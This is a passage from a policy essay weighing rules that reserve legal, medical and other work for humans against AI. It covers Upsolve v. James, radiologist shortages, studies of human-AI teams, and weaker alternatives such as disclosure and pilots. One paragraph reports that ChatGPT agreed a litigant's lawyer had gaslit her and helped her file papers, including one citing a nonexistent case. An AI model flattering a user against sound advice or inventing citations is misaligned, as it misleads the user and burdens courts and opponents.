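Even a preference that will fade can be a good reason to give someone a choice now. A patient who wants a human therapist doesn't have to prove that humans are better, just as Perna didn't have to prove that Pirozzi was the best urologist in New Jersey. But her preference doesn't justify requiring a human therapist for the next patient, who may want the machine.

The question is harder when one group's preference affects everybody. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which homes had defective water pipes. As Huq recounts, the city stopped using it in 2018 under community pressure and went back to human judgment, and then found far fewer defective pipes per attempt. Nobody needs a personal relationship with the official who decides where to dig, and families with bad pipes had to wait longer for the city to find them.

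Legislatures don't have to limit themselves to philosophically sound reasons. In describing how new human rights have come about, Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers and campaigners have justified them by citing broad political support as well as moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Popular support doesn't show that a right to a human decision protects anything important, but it may be enough for an ordinary law that voters can repeal.

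Suppose a Black defendant asks for an AI judge because he has read the research on how human judges treat Black defendants. If the state owes him a human judge, he should be able to waive that right, as American defendants can often waive a jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that other citizens also have a stake in who judges, and Dorfman and Harel could say the same about who condemns. If either pair is right, the choice isn't his alone. Of the arguments considered here, only this kind could justify requiring a human for everyone, and it concerns courts and punishment, so it gives no reason to stop someone from seeing a machine about his drinking.

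The choice of a human is worth little to people who can't afford one. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to describe how well-off people keep human service, including human lawyers, while others get automated approximations. People who have lost the capacity to choose face a different problem, because somebody or something has to speak for them.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 adults in Singapore trained an AI agent to decide for them whether doctors should try to restart their hearts in five imagined situations. The agent's decisions matched theirs 86.7% of the time. Earlier research found that human proxies get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases, but the comparison favors the agent because the participants had just told it what they valued and nobody was actually dying. Some participants wanted a human to approve the agent's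 decisions.

Six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Without a machine, the decision may fall to a stranger who knows nothing about their wishes, and it is hard to see what they would gain from the stranger being human. Another woman might want her daughter to decide because her daughter loves her, even if a machine would predict her wishes more accurately. She can put that preference in writing while she is well.

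## What do these rules cost, and would a weaker rule do?

A woman who wants her daughter to speak for her, even though a machine would predict her wishes better, accepts the risk of error for herself. A rule that requires a human for everyone also burdens people who never asked for a human. Some pay a professional's fee for work a machine could do for almost nothing. Others wait months or go without help. Where the machine is better at the job, even those who get a professional get a worse result.

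### No lawyer, and a month's wait for a scan

The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to someone accused of a crime, but not to someone facing eviction. Low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid offices across the country. That figure comes from a study the Corporation published in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so free chatbots may have changed it since. The legal aid offices turn away 49% of eligible applicants, about 1.8 million people a year, and fully represent only 29% of the people they help, according to the Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. In England and Wales, more than 22% of the population has an unmet legal need, according to New Law Journal's *Legal needs not being met* (2024).

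A lack of funding also keeps people from getting legal help. The Corporation thinks it could serve every eligible applicant with $2.14 billion a year, about four times its current funding, while the White House has proposed ending its grants. But as long as legal aid offices turn away half of the people who qualify, licensing rules determine whether those people may get help from anyone else.

In medicine, the drawback is often delay. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030. About four-fifths of the doctors who run radiology departments know of patients who got worse because of delays the shortage caused. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports that nearly a million scan results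 in England took longer than a month. The health service spent £362 million in 2025 on stopgaps such as outside companies and temporary doctors, enough to pay more than 3,000 consultants.

AI has not relieved the shortage so far. Over half of departments use it to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of those say it has had no effect on their workload. One likely explanation is that a radiologist still reads each scan, so the software adds an opinion without reducing the number of scans she has to read. Letting the software report some scans alone would reduce that number, but it would not end the hiring freezes that 38% of departments had in 2025. Requiring a radiologist therefore accounts for only the part of the backlog that a machine could safely have read alone.

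### *Upsolve v. James*

Debt collectors file roughly a quarter of all lawsuits in New York's state courts. In 70% to 90% of these cases, the defendant never responds and loses automatically, according to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Some of these defendants don't owe the money. The state offers defendants a one-page form with boxes to tick, but the boxes mention doctrines such as laches, a defence based on the creditor's unreasonable delay.

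Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to give defendants in debt lawsuits free advice on whether to respond and which boxes to tick. One volunteer was John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners often asked him about these lawsuits. The volunteers would not appear in court or file documents, but both sides agreed that the plan broke New York's law against the unauthorised practice of law, which forbids people without a licence to give legal advice to a particular client.

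Upsolve argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, and in 2022 a judge let the programme go ahead while the case continued. The appeals court withdrew that permission in September 2025. It agreed that legal advice is speech, but held that the law applies regardless of the adviser's message, so the state had to meet only a moderately demanding test. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test and dismissed the case.

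Kaplan reasoned that an untrained adviser may ruin a client's defence, and a dishonest one may hide a conflict of interest. Both dangers are greatest when the client is already facing a lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces passages in which he points out that Upsolve may still publish its training guide, with the same advice about when to tick each box. But it may not tell Udo-Okon's parishioner which box to tick.

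He accepted that New York could have required some targeted training instead of a full licence. The state already exempts people who complete two semesters of law school and work in an approved programme under a lawyer's supervision. But he held that the legislature, not the court, decides how much protection the public needs, so his ruling leaves open whether a weaker rule would be better policy. The US Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's decision (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). Upsolve has appealed against the dismissal, and a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute supports it (Berry and Greenberg, *Upsolve v. James*, 2026).

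New Yorkers already get this kind of advice from "bartenders, barbers, and even chatbots", according to one of Upsolve's lawyers (quoted in Wimer, 2026). *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two studies found signs of AI writing in over 18% of the documents that people without lawyers file in court. A federal court in Illinois now has to decide whether a chatbot that helps with such documents is practising law without a licence.

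In that case, an insurer alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim and later asked her lawyer to reopen it. He told her the settlement ruled this out. She gave ChatGPT his messages and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, produced more than 60 filings, one of which cited a case that didn't exist. If this is true, her lawyer was right, and she preferred a worse adviser that told her what she wanted to hear. The insurer, which had no say in that choice, paid lawyers to respond.

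### Do the rules protect clients or lawyers?

Critics suspect that lawyers restrict legal advice to protect their fees. The history Kalish recounts offers some support for this suspicion and some for the view that the restrictions protect clients. In 1841 the Supreme Court of Illinois rejected a document that an unlicensed agent had signed for a litigant, and said the licensing law protected the litigant from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917, after companies had begun to compete with lawyers for work outside the courtroom, Illinois banned corporations from providing any legal services.

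The professions reply that clients can't judge the quality of what they are buying. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 why that could ruin a market. If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling and mostly bad cars remain. He mentioned licensing doctors and lawyers as one remedy. Dela Torre's case, as the insurer tells it, illustrates the problem fairly well.

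Studies of licensing have found both benefits and waste. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that laws requiring American midwives to get licences between 1900 and 1940 cut deaths among mothers by around 7%. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter state limits on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor raised the price of a routine child health check by 3% to 16%, with no sign of fewer infant deaths or lower malpractice premiums. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a website for hiring home-repair workers and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

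These results are compatible because many midwives in 1900 had no formal training, and a bad one could kill, whereas nurse practitioners had already trained and qualified. Requiring some proof of competence can therefore save lives, while reserving the work to a better-paid profession may only raise the price. None of these studies involved a machine, but the distinction is useful for AI. If clients can't judge quality, somebody else should test it, and a regulator could test a chatbot on a thousand old debt cases much more easily than it could test a lawyer.

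The charge of self-protection also fits some supporters of these rules badly. Legal aid organisations and consumer law experts backed New York against Upsolve, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*. Legal aid lawyers don't charge their clients and turn away half the people who seek their help, so they have little income to protect. The NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice backed Upsolve, so people who work on behalf of poor litigants disagree about this rule.

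### Counting wrong outcomes

In an invented example, 100 people face debt lawsuits and 30 of them can afford a lawyer. The court reaches the correct outcome in 80% of cases where the defendant has a lawyer, 75% where the defendant has help from AI, and 50% where the defendant has no help.

If the law bans AI help, 24 of the 30 people with lawyers and 35 of the other 70 get the correct outcome, a total of 59. If the law allows it and all 70 use it, 52.5 of them get the correct outcome and the total rises to 76.5. The ban's other benefits would have to outweigh 17.5 additional wrong outcomes per hundred people. If the AI is right only 55% of the time, the total with AI is 62.5, so the ban leads to 3.5 more wrong outcomes. Modest benefits, such as sparing opponents and judges many pointless filings, might then justify it.

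So far, everyone who can afford a lawyer has kept one. But some may switch to AI because it is cheaper, especially if they can't tell how good it is.

| AI's accuracy | AI banned | AI allowed, 30 keep their lawyers | AI allowed, everyone uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 59 | 76.5 | 75 |
| 55% | 59 | 62.5 | 55 |

With the weaker system, the ban gives better results once more than 14 of the 30 drop their lawyers. With the stronger system, allowing AI gives much better results even if all 30 drop theirs. So the argument that clients can't judge quality is serious when the system is mediocre, but much weaker when it is nearly as good as a lawyer.

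The example also assumes that people obey the ban. If half of the 70 would use a chatbot anyway, the ban prevents only half as many correct outcomes, and the people who obey it bear the whole loss.

### Does adding a human improve the result?

Many regulators would let the machine work but require a human to take part. Together they sometimes do better than either would alone, but on average they don't. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

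*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. When the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that combinations also tended to do badly at making decisions and well at creating content, and that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro's team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

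The loss has since reappeared, so that result may not mean that people were learning to work with AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of the review that includes many more studies of generative AI, finds that combinations of people and AI do 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two does better alone. The second figure is based on 171 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Results vary widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

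A competent reviewer could make things worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor who would get 75 right on her own reviews them all. She corrects four of the machine's ten mistakes but overrules eight of its correct answers, which leaves 86 right. She can point to the four patients she helped, but nobody may ever notice that she introduced eight new errors.

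Recent medical trials fit this pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the AI and the clinician each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and differed. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% when they worked without AI. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial gives no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI's accuracy, though it doesn't prove that doing so reduced it, because the gap between the AI and the combinations could be chance.

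In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. That improvement is a good reason to give doctors the software. To justify requiring a doctor, a study would have to show that doctors using the software do better than the software alone.

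Human review also takes time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the 2024 trial where access to an AI model barely improved 50 physicians' scores, the physicians spent 519 seconds on each case with the model and 565 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. If a doctor still has to spend nearly nine minutes on every case, the waiting list will hardly get shorter.

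### How much work do such rules affect?

People lose nothing from a rule that reserves a task for humans while no machine can do the task. They lose more as machines improve, even if the rule stays the same. Dominski and colleagues score tasks out of 100 for how much of the work AI could take over. The share of tasks scoring 50 or more rises from 8% with early chatbots to 41% with the AI agents of 2026. But the researchers don't separate legal authority from the other advantages a person may have, so the scores can't isolate the effect of rules.

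*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) comes closer. It used two language models to rate 18,796 work tasks by how far a person could hand each one to an AI agent, and weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. It estimates that 35.2% of working time goes to tasks that people could hand over at least in substantial part, and only 2.5% to tasks they could hand over in full. The models also identified barriers to handing tasks over. One was accountability, meaning that law, a licence or liability requires a human to perform or sign the task. It applied to 44.8% of professionals' work, 35.5% of managers' and 10.8% of clerks'.

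Abolishing every such requirement would free less than 44.8% of professional work for machines, because many tasks face several barriers at once. The models also rated 50.2% of professional work as dependent on personal trust and 64.2% as dependent on systems, data or places that an agent can't normally reach. These ratings were made without looking up any laws, and they differed on how much an agent can do. One model's ratings would have given 51.4% instead of 35.2%. The estimate still indicates that requirements for a human are common enough in professional work that keeping one for no good reason could be expensive.

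### Six weaker rules

Legislators can adopt rules weaker than requiring a human to perform the act in person, but each serves some of the reasons for that requirement and neglects others.

| Rule | What it serves best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people that a machine is doing the act | The right to refuse | Most people can't judge the machine |
| Name a person or company that must answer for it | Accountability | Comes into play after the harm |
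| Provide a human on request | Presence | People may not know to ask |
| Have a human attend while the machine acts | Competence in an emergency | Saves little labour |
| Test machines and people separately | Competence, comprehension and skills | Gives nobody company |
| Run a pilot that ends on a fixed date | Evidence of competence | Too small to reveal rare harms |

Disclosure is inexpensive, and people can't refuse a machine they don't know about. But an "AI" label offers almost no protection against bad advice, because it doesn't show how good the advice is. A notice that the system gets 75% of debt cases right, compared with 80% for lawyers and 50% for people on their own, would let a defendant make a sensible choice, but someone would have to test the system first.

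*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises an opinion piece that would put responsibility on the organisations that develop and deploy the AI. They would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits and any conflicts of interest, keep records, provide human oversight and pay for foreseeable harm. Most of this is sensible, because those organisations can fix the system and a lone professional usually can't. Human oversight needs the same proof as any other safeguard, since a reviewer may make a good system worse.

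A right to a human on request takes up professionals' time only when someone uses it. Under Pennsylvania's Act 61, for example, a patient can still insist on hearing from the physician. If one patient in ten asks, the hospital needs a tenth of the physicians' time that a universal rule would take. But someone who would have to wait six weeks for the human doesn't have much of a choice, so the law should limit the wait.

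Requiring a human to attend makes sense when things can go wrong within minutes, as in surgery. But if each robot needs its own surgeon, the hospital can't treat more patients than before. Suppose instead that one surgeon covers four robots, and each operation has a 2% chance of needing her. In about one in 430 groups of four operations, two or more would need her, though perhaps not at the same moment. A hospital could weigh that risk against the number of patients who would otherwise die on the waiting list. For a debt form or a repeat prescription, where a few hours' delay rarely matters, having someone on call would work as well as having them there.

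Testing the machine and the professional separately serves more of the reasons for requiring a human than any other weaker rule. A regulator can test the machine before anyone relies on it and after every major update, and professionals can show that they still understand the work by doing some of it without AI. But no test can enable a machine to keep a dying man company or give it the authority to drop Huffman's claim.

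A pilot programme with an end date, or sunset date, is useful when nobody knows how well a system will work, because someone has to review the results before the permission can continue. Unikowsky's proposal for self-represented litigants could be tested this way. But a pilot with 3,000 cases and no serious harm shows only that the true rate of serious harm is probably below one in 1,000, which is reassuring for parking appeals but not for anaesthetics. Bans usually prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that might justify lifting them. A legislature could put a sunset date on a ban too, so that the profession would have to produce evidence to keep it.

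New York could combine several of these rules by letting a company offer debt defendants a chatbot that fills in the one-page form. The chatbot would first have to pass a test on old cases, and it would have to show users its accuracy and refer anyone who asked to a legal aid lawyer. The company would pay for the chatbot's errors, and the permission would lapse after two years unless the legislature renewed it. Under the rule that Judge Kaplan upheld, Udo-Okon still couldn't tell a parishioner which box to tick, though he could sit beside her while she used the chatbot.
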